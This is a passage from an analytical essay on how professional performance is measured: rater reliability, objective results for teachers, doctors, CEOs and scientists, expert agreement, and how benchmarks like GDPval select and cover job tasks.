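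Part of the supervisors' share was leniency. At the manufacturer, 17% to 22% of the variance came from some supervisors giving higher marks than others, and 26% to 34% came from individual supervisors having an unusually high or low opinion of particular workers. An employer can reduce the effect of leniency by comparing each score with that supervisor's average, although a supervisor with an excellent team will then look lenient. This adjustment doesn't correct for a supervisor's opinion of one particular worker.

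The separate qualities on the long form accounted for only 1% to 11% of the variance, so supervisors were mainly recording a general impression. This fits with the general factor in ratings and the halo effect that inflates it.

### Whether the differences are errors

Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, think it is often wrong to treat a difference between raters as a fault, as everything so far has done. A boss sees an accountant's finished reports and missed deadlines, while a trainee sees whether the accountant explains things patiently. If the accountant writes excellent reports and snaps at trainees, the boss and the trainee would both be right to give different ratings.

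Lance and colleagues describe a way to test whether the view peculiar to supervisors or to peers is mere bias. If it is, it should be unrelated to independent facts about the worker. In a study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, researchers compared the distinctive views of supervisors, peers and the mechanics themselves with measures such as mechanical aptitude, technical school grades and job knowledge. Eight of 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, where chance would produce about one. A study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties had much the same result. In a study of 440 executive MBA students, subordinates' distinctive view was most strongly related to leadership skill, and peers' to interpersonal skill.

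This is fairly good evidence that people in different roles see different parts of a job. It is weaker evidence about two people in the same role, and Lance and colleagues acknowledge that two supervisors are not interchangeable either. But two supervisors can also see different things. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an employee whom one supervisor knows from meetings with clients and another from managing logistics. They also cite research in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters watch the same person at the same time, and where provisional estimates of reliability are around 0.80. The jobs differ too, so this is not a clean comparison with 0.65, but it suggests that some disagreement comes from seeing different work. (Graders in a benchmark don't have this problem, since they all look at the same deliverable.)

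Nobody knows how much of the difference between supervisors' ratings reflects real variation in a worker's performance. Jackson and colleagues made a rough estimate from assessment centres, where job candidates do several exercises while assessors watch. Between 34% and 38% of the variance in those ratings came from candidates doing better at some exercises than at others. If the same share of supervisors' systematic differences is real, the reliability of overall scores at the manufacturer rises from 0.50 to as much as 0.69. This is a big assumption, because the designers of assessment centres choose exercises that differ. Jackson and colleagues do not present the estimate as final.

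More recent work has not settled the matter. Loignon and colleagues (2024) describe two samples of leadership ratings in which shared views accounted for only half the variance and the rest was specific to sources such as peers or direct reports. Schroder, Ingold and colleagues (2025), in *Blind Spots in Assessing and Predicting Key Dimensions of Job Performance*, point out that researchers usually ask supervisors how well employees do their tasks, but often ask the employees themselves about misconduct. There is no standard practice for helping colleagues and similar behaviour. Whose view counts therefore depends partly on which aspect of the job a researcher is measuring.

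Foster and colleagues argued that the person being rated accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in ratings, and that hiring tests should get credit for predicting most of what they could. Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, replied that this quarter is only what raters in every role have in common. If two bosses agree that an accountant is good with clients, but the accountant's peers have no idea, the bosses' ratings are still consistent with each other and a test might predict them. Sackett and colleagues regrouped Jackson and colleagues' 2020 results, set aside anything that raises or lowers everyone's score alike, and found that 67.7% of the variance between workers was consistent across raters. That is close to the 0.65 in the newer studies.

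Foster's quarter and Sackett's two-thirds mostly measure different things. Only a small part of any one rating reflects a judgment that bosses, peers and subordinates would all support, but much more of it reflects what another boss would think. An earlier meta-analysis, which Lance and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of just 0.22 between raters at different levels of an organization.

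For the 392 managers at the manufacturer, Jackson and colleagues estimated a reliability as low as 0.31 if differences between roles count as error, and at least 0.81 if they count as information. Their figure for supervisors' overall scores was 0.50, and Sackett and colleagues' regrouping gives 0.68. All these figures come from the same ratings, though the calculations also differ in how many marks they average. Shen and colleagues, like Cucina and Hayes, would count only what supervisors agree on. But an organization that wants to know how its managers treat their staff has good reason to count the subordinates' view as well.

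### What more raters can fix

An employer who does not trust one supervisor's scores can average the scores of several. Suppose a fraction *r* of the variance in each supervisor's scores is shared with the others, and the remaining 1 − *r* is independent error. Averaging over *k* supervisors leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is then *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

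At the newer estimate of 0.65, five supervisors are enough for a reliability of 0.90. For managers, at 0.57, it takes seven, and at the old figure of 0.52 it would take nine. Few workers have five direct supervisors. Even at a reliability of 0.90, two separate panels of five would rank about one in seven random pairs of workers in a different order.

The formula treats all differences between supervisors' ratings as error that averaging will cancel out. Wang, Myeong and Oswald (2024), in *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart*, warn that averaging works well only if this is true and if what the ratings have in common is relevant to the job. Averaging preserves a prejudice that supervisors share and dilutes a true observation that only one of them made.

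Averaging also fails when supervisors hold different standards, because the ranking then depends on how many supervisors with each standard the firm happens to employ. In the earlier example, accountant A is more accurate, and accountant B is faster and better with clients. Some supervisors give accuracy 60% of the weight and score A at 7.2 and B at 6.6. The others weight accuracy, speed and client work equally and score A at 6 and B at 7. If 60% of the supervisors favour accuracy, B is ahead on average by 6.76 to 6.72. If 65% do, A is ahead by 6.78 to 6.74.

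Averaging supervisors' ratings resolves only disagreement in judgement. The formula for the reliability of the average gives the same result whether supervisors differ because they are inconsistent or because they want different things. High reliability means only that another panel drawn from the same mix of supervisors would produce much the same average.

Some evidence suggests that supervisors' own inconsistency does not fully explain why they disagree with one another. In the 1996 analysis, one supervisor's ratings on two occasions had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 between different supervisors, or 0.65 in the newer estimate. But supervisors may repeat a rating partly because they remember it, see the same part of the job each time, or have a lasting fondness for the worker, so the gap may reflect more than disagreement about standards.

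Wang and colleagues recommend training raters in a common standard, based on a careful study of what the job involves. They expect this to improve agreement and reduce the number of raters an employer needs. But somebody has to choose the standard first, and supervisors could learn to agree almost perfectly on either set of weights.

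## Whether counting results settles the matter

An employer who distrusts supervisors' opinions could instead count results, such as sales closed, patients who recovered, or tax returns filed without an error. Two people who count the same sales should reach the same number, which removes the disagreement between raters. But a count is a better criterion than a rating only if it reflects how well someone did the job, and counts can have all the faults that Brogden and Taylor described.

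### Ratings and results for the same workers

An employer's choice between ratings and results matters because the two often rank workers differently. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer et al., 1995) combined studies that had both ratings and objective measures of the same workers, and found an average correlation of 0.389 after correcting for measurement error. At that correlation, ratings and results put two randomly chosen workers in the same order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two supervisors agree on the order 73% of the time.

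The correction is supposed to remove the effect of careless ratings and unlucky sales months, so the low figure suggests that ratings and results mostly measure different things.

Part of the explanation is that researchers often compared a supervisor's overall opinion with a narrow count. When the rating and the count covered the same thing, such as the amount a worker produced, Bommer and colleagues found much closer agreement and thought either measure could reasonably replace the other. Supervisors can apparently tell who produces a lot, but they also consider other things when they give an overall rating.

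The other things that influence a rating may be relevant to how well someone does the job, such as the hours an accountant spends helping trainees, or irrelevant, such as a friendship on the golf course. The correlation between the count and the rating cannot show by itself whether the count omits part of the job or the rating includes something irrelevant.

For hiring, the choice of criterion sometimes makes little difference. Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) studied 212 maintenance, mechanic and field service workers and found that a set of cognitive tests predicted supervisors' ratings about as well as it predicted the quantity of work. But the two criteria could still rank the workers differently, because a test can have a correlation of 0.3 with each of two measures that are almost unrelated to each other.

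### The same worker's results at different times

An objective measure can be unstable, though people tend to assume otherwise. "Objective" means only that nobody's opinion enters into the record, and a perfectly accurate record can still be mostly luck. A trial lawyer's wins depend on which cases come in, and a salesperson's total may depend on whether one large customer renews.

A worker's results can vary over time because the worker has changed or because the measure is noisy. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis, separates these two causes. It uses "stability" for how well workers' true ranking holds over time, and "test-retest reliability" for how closely repeated measurements would agree if nobody had changed. Test-retest reliability was highest (0.83) for ratings in simple jobs and lowest (0.50) for objective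 measures in complex jobs.

At a reliability of 0.50, two sets of results put a random pair of workers in the same order 67% of the time, even if neither worker has changed. At 0.83, they do so 81% of the time. This comparison may overstate how much more reliable ratings are, since supervisors can remember their last rating and a sales ledger starts again from zero. Still, professional jobs are complex, so results are least reliable in the work that claims about AI and professionals usually concern.

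Averaging results over time makes them more reliable, as averaging over raters does. By the formula from the previous section, nine periods of results would raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.90. But people change in the meantime. In the meta-analysis, the stability of performance over one year was between 0.67 and 0.85, and the correlations fell further as the interval grew. Someone who collects nine years of results to cancel out the luck will therefore get an accurate average of performance that changed considerably over those years.

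### Teachers

Schools have tried harder than most employers to measure professional success by results. The usual measure is a teacher's "value-added", the average difference between pupils' actual test scores and the scores statisticians predicted from their earlier scores and other information. A teacher whose pupils have low scores can still have high value-added if those scores are better than predicted. The main alternative is for a trained observer to watch lessons and score them on a standard form.

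The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Gates Foundation funded, compared teachers' observation scores with their pupils' test gains. For the project's report, *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), about 900 trained raters used five observation forms to score 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 teachers. On all five forms, teachers with higher scores also had pupils who gained more on tests. Guarino and Stacy's *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) describes the relationship as weak and the reliability of the observation scores as somewhat low. The same teacher often got a different score from a different observer or for a different lesson, so the project recommended averaging scores across several observers and lessons.

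Gill, Shoji and colleagues (2016) later analysed the project's data for the US Department of Education in *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments*. They found that eight of ten dimensions of teaching appear on all five forms, so the designers largely agreed on what to look for. All seven dimensions with usable data had a modest relationship with value-added. The relationship was strongest and most consistent for classroom management, the ability to keep a class orderly. Observers also gave teachers their highest marks for this. On one form, more than two-thirds of the scores for managing behaviour were "proficient" or better, compared with 34% for the use of questions and discussion.

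The observation forms used in the MET project left out planning and other work that a video doesn't show, so the scores measured only part of the job. The scores also depended partly on the pupils. Part of the project assigned teachers to classes at random, which let Gill and colleagues separate the effect of the class from the skill of the teacher. They found that on two of the three forms for English lessons, teachers with more pupils from racial and ethnic minorities tended to get lower scores.

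Economists have argued mainly about whether value-added has the same problem. If a headteacher gives a favourite colleague the most promising pupils, and the pupils' earlier scores do not fully reflect that promise, the colleague will look more effective than he or she is. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, looked for this bias in school and tax records of more than a million children. In one test, they found that when a teacher with high value-added moved to a school, scores in that teacher's grade rose by about the predicted amount, as they should if the estimates are right. They concluded that the measure has little bias as long as it takes pupils' earlier scores into account.

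Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, got the same results from North Carolina data but did not accept the conclusion. He found that when teachers changed schools, the preparation of the incoming pupils tended to change too, so some of the rise in scores would have happened anyway. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance due to bias was perhaps 10% to 35% as large as the variance in teachers' true effects. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that Rothstein's way of filling in missing data creates bias, and that his test for changes in preparation would reject research designs known to be valid.

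The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose Rothstein is right and the bias is unrelated to how good a teacher is. With enough years of data to remove the noise, value-added would correlate at 0.86 to 0.95 with a teacher's true effect on test scores, and would put two randomly chosen teachers in the right order 83% to 90% of the time. Both sides would therefore accept that we can learn a good deal from value-added about who raises test scores.

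Better data on test scores will not decide whether a good teacher is one who raises them. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist C. Kirabo Jackson measured how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected absences, suspensions, grades and whether pupils moved up a year on time. Teachers who improved these outcomes were often not the ones who improved test scores, and teachers' effects on these outcomes predicted who would finish high school better than their effects on test scores did. Two parents could read the same figures and want different teachers if one cares most about graduation and the other about algebra.

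The MET project combined the measures. According to CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, the project's researchers concluded that the best index gives test scores between a third and a half of the weight, and observations and pupil surveys the rest. But in its 2012 report, the project defined the validity of an observation form as its relationship to student outcomes, chiefly gains on tests. It therefore judged the alternatives to test scores largely by how well they predict test scores. That standard is reasonable, but somebody who thinks observers see things that tests miss has no reason to accept it.

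### Doctors

Even in medicine, where almost everyone agrees that patients should survive, it is hard to judge one doctor by counting deaths, because deaths are rare and depend heavily on how ill the patients were. Suppose two surgeons operate on equally ill patients, and each patient has a 2% chance of dying with one surgeon and a 4% chance with the other. After 100 operations each, there is still a little over a one-in-four chance that the worse surgeon has lost no more patients than the better one.

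Hospitals therefore often measure whether doctors follow recommended procedures, such as prescribing aspirin after a heart attack. Doctors control whether they follow a procedure, and each patient provides an observation. *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared such measures with death rates at 962 American hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Together, the measures explained only 6% of the differences between hospitals in deaths within 30 days. With a correlation that weak (about 0.24), the hospital that followed the procedures more often would have the lower death rate in 58% of pairs. The procedures can still be worth following, because a treatment that nearly every hospital gives doesn't explain much of the difference between them, even if it works.

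Researchers also disagree on whether more satisfied patients are more likely to survive. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed almost 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter spent more on health care and had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter. Doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary treatment. Very ill people may also get more of a doctor's time and appreciate it, which a study of this kind cannot fully rule out. But a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues (2013) found that good patient experience generally went together with safer and more effective care.

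One study did find that opinions and results match well. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. Complications occurred in 14.5% of operations by surgeons rated in the bottom quarter for skill and 5.2% of those by surgeons in the top quarter. The conditions were unusually good because the raters were specialists watching a single procedure, each surgeon had many raters, and the quality of the handiwork directly affects whether the patient bleeds. Even so, the study covers only technique, not other parts of the job such as deciding whether to operate.

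Counting results can also change them. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. The adjustments used information in the record, but surgeons could see more than that when deciding whether to accept a patient. Once a surgeon's reputation depended on the death rate, the rate partly measured willingness to turn patients away.

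### Chief executives

A company's profit is about as objective as a result can be, and boards base chief executives' pay partly on it. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Bertrand and Mullainathan examined whether boards can tell a good executive from a lucky one. American oil companies earn more when the world price of oil rises, and their chief executives do not control that price. If boards were paying for skill, they would ignore these gains. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that pay rose about as much for a dollar of profit that came from luck as for any other dollar. They found similar results for changes in exchange rates and in industry-wide conditions. Boards with a large shareholder among their members paid less for luck.

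Researchers have tried to do better than the boards by dividing the differences in profit into parts due to the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Markus Fitza pointed out in 2014 that, with this method, luck can look like skill. Suppose every chief executive serves for five years and each year's profit is as random as the throw of a die. The executives' five-year averages will still differ, with a fifth of the variance of single years. A simple calculation would attribute 20% of the differences in yearly profit to the executives, although they had no effect. Fitza thought most of the effect found in earlier studies could be chance of this kind.

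Quigley and Graffin replied in 2017 with a statistical model that gives less weight to an average based on only a few years. They still found an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered the same year that most of the effect was still due to chance. They disagree about how to separate a leader's effect from chance with so few years of data, and no company can repeat those years with someone else in charge.

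There is better evidence that chief executives matter in general. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) found that Danish companies earned less when the chief executive was in hospital. Illness affects good and bad executives alike, so this is a fairly clean experiment. But it measures the average value of having a chief executive at work, across thousands of companies, and cannot identify which executives are good. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), say that many of the successes described in business books about leaders who followed their instincts "owe more to luck than to genius".

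Profit would be an incomplete measure of success even if luck played no part in it. A chief executive can raise this year's profit by cutting research that would have paid off in ten years. Shareholders, employees and customers may also want different things from the same company, and statistical models can't resolve that disagreement.

### Scientists

Scientists regularly review one another's papers and grant applications for journals and funders. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. The reviewers' written comments suggest one reason. Reviewers tended to give an application a worse score when they listed more weaknesses in it, but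 they differed in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

That result probably exaggerates the problem, because all 25 applications had won funding, either straight away or after revision. As with workers, it is harder to agree on how to rank 25 good applications than to separate good ones from bad ones.

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions spanning the full range of quality to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39%. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown more than fivefold, the committees disagreed on 23%.

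Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, compared its reviews with a result that other scientists might accept, the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with better scores received more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

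This is useful evidence about reviewers only if citations measure the quality of a paper. Scientists cite papers for many reasons, including to say that they are wrong, and a paper in a large field has more potential citers than an equally good one in a small field. The count also depends on when it is taken. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. A university that counts citations after three years would therefore tend to undervalue highly novel papers. Many scientists would say that neither a reviewer's score nor a citation count is what they mean by good science, but they have no third measure that most of them accept.

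### Fields with an accepted score

In a few fields, hardly anyone disputes the score. A chess rating depends only on a player's results against other rated players, and anyone can check its predictions. In the standard system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. A 200-point lead should therefore give an average score of about 0.76. If it doesn't, the ratings adjust. Kahneman and Klein describe such standardized measures as rare. Researchers who study experts at work usually have to ask professionals which of their colleagues are best.

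Weather forecasters also have an accepted kind of score. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, so a forecast of an 80% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Over many days, forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating the chance they believe. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed. The differences between tasks were much greater than those between forecasters. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters are less successful at predicting hail.

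To explain why some fields have reliable experts, the psychologist James Shanteau argues in *Competence in experts* (1992) that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Kahneman and Klein report his two lists of fields. Experienced people performed well in fields including chess, astronomy, accounting, livestock judging and insurance analysis. They performed poorly in others, including stockbroking, clinical psychology, college admissions, personnel selection and judging in court.

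According to *Competence in experts summary*, the tasks on the first list tend to concern things more than people's behaviour, to recur in much the same form, to be fairly predictable, and to let the expert find out afterwards what happened. A livestock judge looks at an animal that doesn't change during the judging. A personnel manager predicts how an applicant will behave in a job that will change, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

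Kahneman and Klein reduce this to two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for reliable cues to exist, and people must have enough opportunity to learn them. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. They tell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He would have scored very well on a count of correct predictions, but he was infecting the patients himself, because he examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands in between.

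Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are reliable at some of their tasks and unreliable at others. Auditors may be expert at checking money that customers owe a firm and much less good at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. So an accepted score usually measures skill at a particular task, and a profession with good scores for some tasks may have none for the rest. Even a chess rating measures only how well someone plays, and a chess professional who coaches children for a living may be much better at that job than a higher-rated rival.

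### Whether experts have to agree

When a profession has no accepted score, we can still check whether its experts agree. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. If one radiologist sees a tumour where another sees healthy tissue on the same scan, at least one of them is wrong. If the members of a field regularly contradict each other, many of them must be wrong, and an outsider can't tell which.

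Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, applied this standard to wine judges, requiring them to agree with their own earlier scores for a wine and with each other. Ashton compared them with experts in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, people agreed with themselves more than with each other, as supervisors do. Wine judges did worse on both measures than the average in the other fields, and Ashton found little reason to regard them as experts.

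Other fields show considerable agreement. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, but only 0.60 between people predicting how many advertising pages a magazine would sell. Economists who start from the same statistics and textbooks will tend to reach the same forecast even if it is wrong, so a high correlation between them does not mean that they were nearly always right.

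David Weiss and Shanteau's main objection to Einhorn was that experts can agree on poor answers, as doctors did for centuries about bloodletting. Roger Cooke collects experts' forecasts of quantities whose true values later become known. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), he found that how much the experts on a panel agreed did not predict how well the panel performed.

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a test of expertise that requires neither a right answer nor a second expert. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, they argue that experts must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index divides the variation in a judge's scores across different cases by the variation in their scores when the same case is repeated. A teacher who gives every essay 60 is perfectly consistent but gets no credit, because the marks do not distinguish between essays.

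Their test is also only a necessary condition, since a teacher who marks strictly by length would do very well on it. Nor does it always pick out the people one would expect. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher.

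Many professionals never face a test of this kind. Weiss and Shanteau (2012), in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, describe "privileged experts", whose standing rests on education or experience and whose judgements hardly anyone checks. They would replace this standing with certificates that cover a particular task, depend on performance and expire. These would suit radiologists better than film critics, because doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a tumour.

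Einhorn's argument also assumes that when experts disagree, at least one of them is mistaken about a fact. That is true of the scan, but not of two headteachers who disagree about a colleague because one values exam results and the other values keeping pupils in school. Neither has misread the evidence, and their disagreement is no reason to think either of them incompetent. Einhorn's requirement therefore works for disagreement in judgement but not for disagreement about standards.

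Whether people agree on what counts as success in a profession therefore depends on which part of the profession they are judging. They agree almost completely on a few activities with a clear aim and quick feedback, such as winning a chess game or forecasting tomorrow's temperature. They agree partly on teaching and medicine. Few people would deny that pupils should learn and patients should survive, and both observers and results can identify some of those doing badly. People agree least about which of two competent scientists or chief executives is better, where opinions conflict and the results are slow, noisy or open to dispute. People have not agreed in any of these four professions on how much each kind of success should count, and more results would not settle that question.

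## What is lost when a job is turned into test tasks

Nobody can put a whole job into a test, so test makers divide the job into tasks and choose some of them. A claim that AI matches professionals then depends on whether the tasks left out resemble the ones chosen.

### O*NET's list of tasks

Many test makers start with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It divides American work into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks for them. For lawyers it lists 22, including drafting wills and contracts, advising clients, presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants. Its *Task Statements* file labels each task "core" or "supplemental" and gives the number of workers who supplied information. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) quotes a common definition of a task as "the smallest unit of activity with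 a meaningful outcome".

The O*NET task list has gaps. For *TaskNet* (2026), Wang, Haupt and colleagues interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 tasks, 79 of which had no counterpart in O*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). When the researchers checked both lists against the accounts of other workers, O*NET covered 79% of the tasks these workers reported and TaskNet covered 89%. But TaskNet matched only 75% of O*NET's entries for the six occupations (EconoTimes, *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*), so neither list is complete. Jobs also change, and five of the tasks were new or different because of AI, such as reviewing legal material that an AI system had written.

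Even if the list of tasks were perfect, the share of tasks a test covers would not equal the share of the job it covers, because some tasks take far more time than others. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate how workers divide their time among 12,495 O*NET tasks, using survey answers about how often they do each one. To convert frequency to time, they have to assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long, which is implausible for a lawyer who both signs letters and argues trials. The time a task takes also doesn't measure its importance, since a surgeon may need only ten minutes to make a decision as important as not operating.

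### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, leaves out work done away from a computer, which may be up to 40% of the work in any occupation it covers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They had an AI model label each O*NET task as digital or not, and gave more weight to tasks that O*NET's surveys rated as relevant, important and frequent. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

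Professionals then wrote the tasks based on work they had done. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each task went through about five reviews. On average, professionals rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 for how well they represented their occupation. This is good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic, but it doesn't show that together they make up the job.

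OpenAI has published 220 of the test tasks, five for each occupation. They involve 25 of O*NET's 35 skills and 26 of its 41 broad work activities. But they involve only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks (14%), or about five of the 33 in an average occupation. Most of the test tasks involve several O*NET tasks, but the total is low because they often involve the same ones. The full set probably covers more.

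Patwardhan and colleagues say openly that they excluded manual work and tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, communication between people, or extensive tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but can't easily write down. They also had a reviewer confirm that another member of the occupation could complete each task from the context provided. This rule is sensible, since a test that only its author could pass would be useless, but it also removes work that depends on knowing a particular client, such as when an accountant remembers that a client always forgets to mention a rental property. In the later conference version, they describe the contents as "digital knowledge-work tasks", which is narrower and more accurate than the "real-world economically valuable tasks" of the 2025 abstract.

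### What happened when the requests got shorter

OpenAI also tested how much the detail in the prompts helps by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. GPT-5 did worse with them, and in particular struggled to work out the missing context.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The researchers used an earlier version of the tasks, so the scores are not comparable with GDPval's main results, and they report no scores for professionals working from the short prompts. Professionals might also have done worse, but at work they could have asked the client what was wanted. GDPval excludes that kind of communication.

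It is also unclear how much detail real requests contain. Professionals judged 89% of GDPval's original prompts to be well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But Patwardhan and colleagues say that in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task involves. Both can be true. A professional may spend a week in meetings before anyone could write such a clear request, and GDPval tests the work that comes after those meetings.

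### Which jobs other benchmarks reach

Other benchmarks could fill the gaps that GDPval leaves. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help develop and test AI, looked at how far they do in October 2026. For Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, the company chose 29 benchmarks in which AI systems carry out realistic work, and had an AI model match every test prompt to O*NET tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have even one covered task, and six of the 22 job families have none. (It is a coincidence that GDPval's public set also reaches 208 tasks.)

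| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Sales | 6 of 22 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Requiring one covered task per occupation is a low bar, since lawyers would meet it even if benchmarks tested only contract drafting. Mercor estimates that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all, though many of those hours go to physical work that nobody would expect an office test to include.

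Mercor calls these results provisional. The true coverage is higher, because its list of benchmarks is incomplete and excludes tests that the best models have already mastered. Mercor also makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but academic researchers found large gaps too. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to O*NET. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any benchmark. Across all 43, the tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs.

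Construction work lacks tests because a chatbot cannot lay bricks, but the scarcity of management tests is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the test examples in their analysis involve it. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Legal work has much better coverage in Mercor's table because Mercor counts occupations with any coverage, while the 0.3% is a share of all test examples, which programming dominates. The benchmarks mainly test getting information and working with computers, and hardly test interacting with other people.

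### Why disputed work is likely to be missing

These gaps may exist partly because test makers need to grade the answers. A tax calculation has one right total, but two partners in an accounting firm may argue for years about whether a colleague was right to drop a difficult client. A test maker with a limited budget will pick the tax calculation. If most test makers do the same, benchmarks will omit the parts of a job on which professionals disagree.

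This would be a case of criterion deficiency that the test's makers would find hard to notice. Graders would agree with one another about the tasks that remained, so the test would look reliable. Its makers might conclude that professionals broadly agree on what good work is, even though the agreement came from selecting tasks that graders agree on.

Wang and colleagues think that "methodological convenience" drives the choice of tasks more than employment or economic value does, and that test makers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. Programming is the obvious example, since a computer can run the code and check whether it passes. Rystrøm and colleagues checked more than 1,300 papers on AI benchmarks against criteria for government work, such as realistic tasks and reporting of cost and fairness, and found no benchmark that met them all. They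 also suspect that designers follow technical "paths of least resistance" and use whatever data is available.

In *Self-building benchmarks* (2025), an experiment in automatic test-making, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler began with 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business, computing and management. The exams had to use only text, require no other software, and come with an answer key so that a computer program could score them. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, were suitable. Much of this loss came from the ban on images and software, which excludes tasks even when their standards are undisputed and their answers clear. But the test materials also had to have predictable outcomes, which allows questions such as how much tax a client owes and rules out most questions on which good accountants would differ.

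Ease of grading doesn't fully explain which tasks benchmarks cover. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover a task if its occupation earned more in total and if earlier research had rated the task as one that AI could affect. Benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about equally exposed to AI. Yet filing the right form by the deadline is surely easier to grade than a legal argument. Test makers evidently also favor occupations that earn more. But earnings don't explain the neglect of management, which Wang and colleagues single out as both economically valuable and underrepresented.

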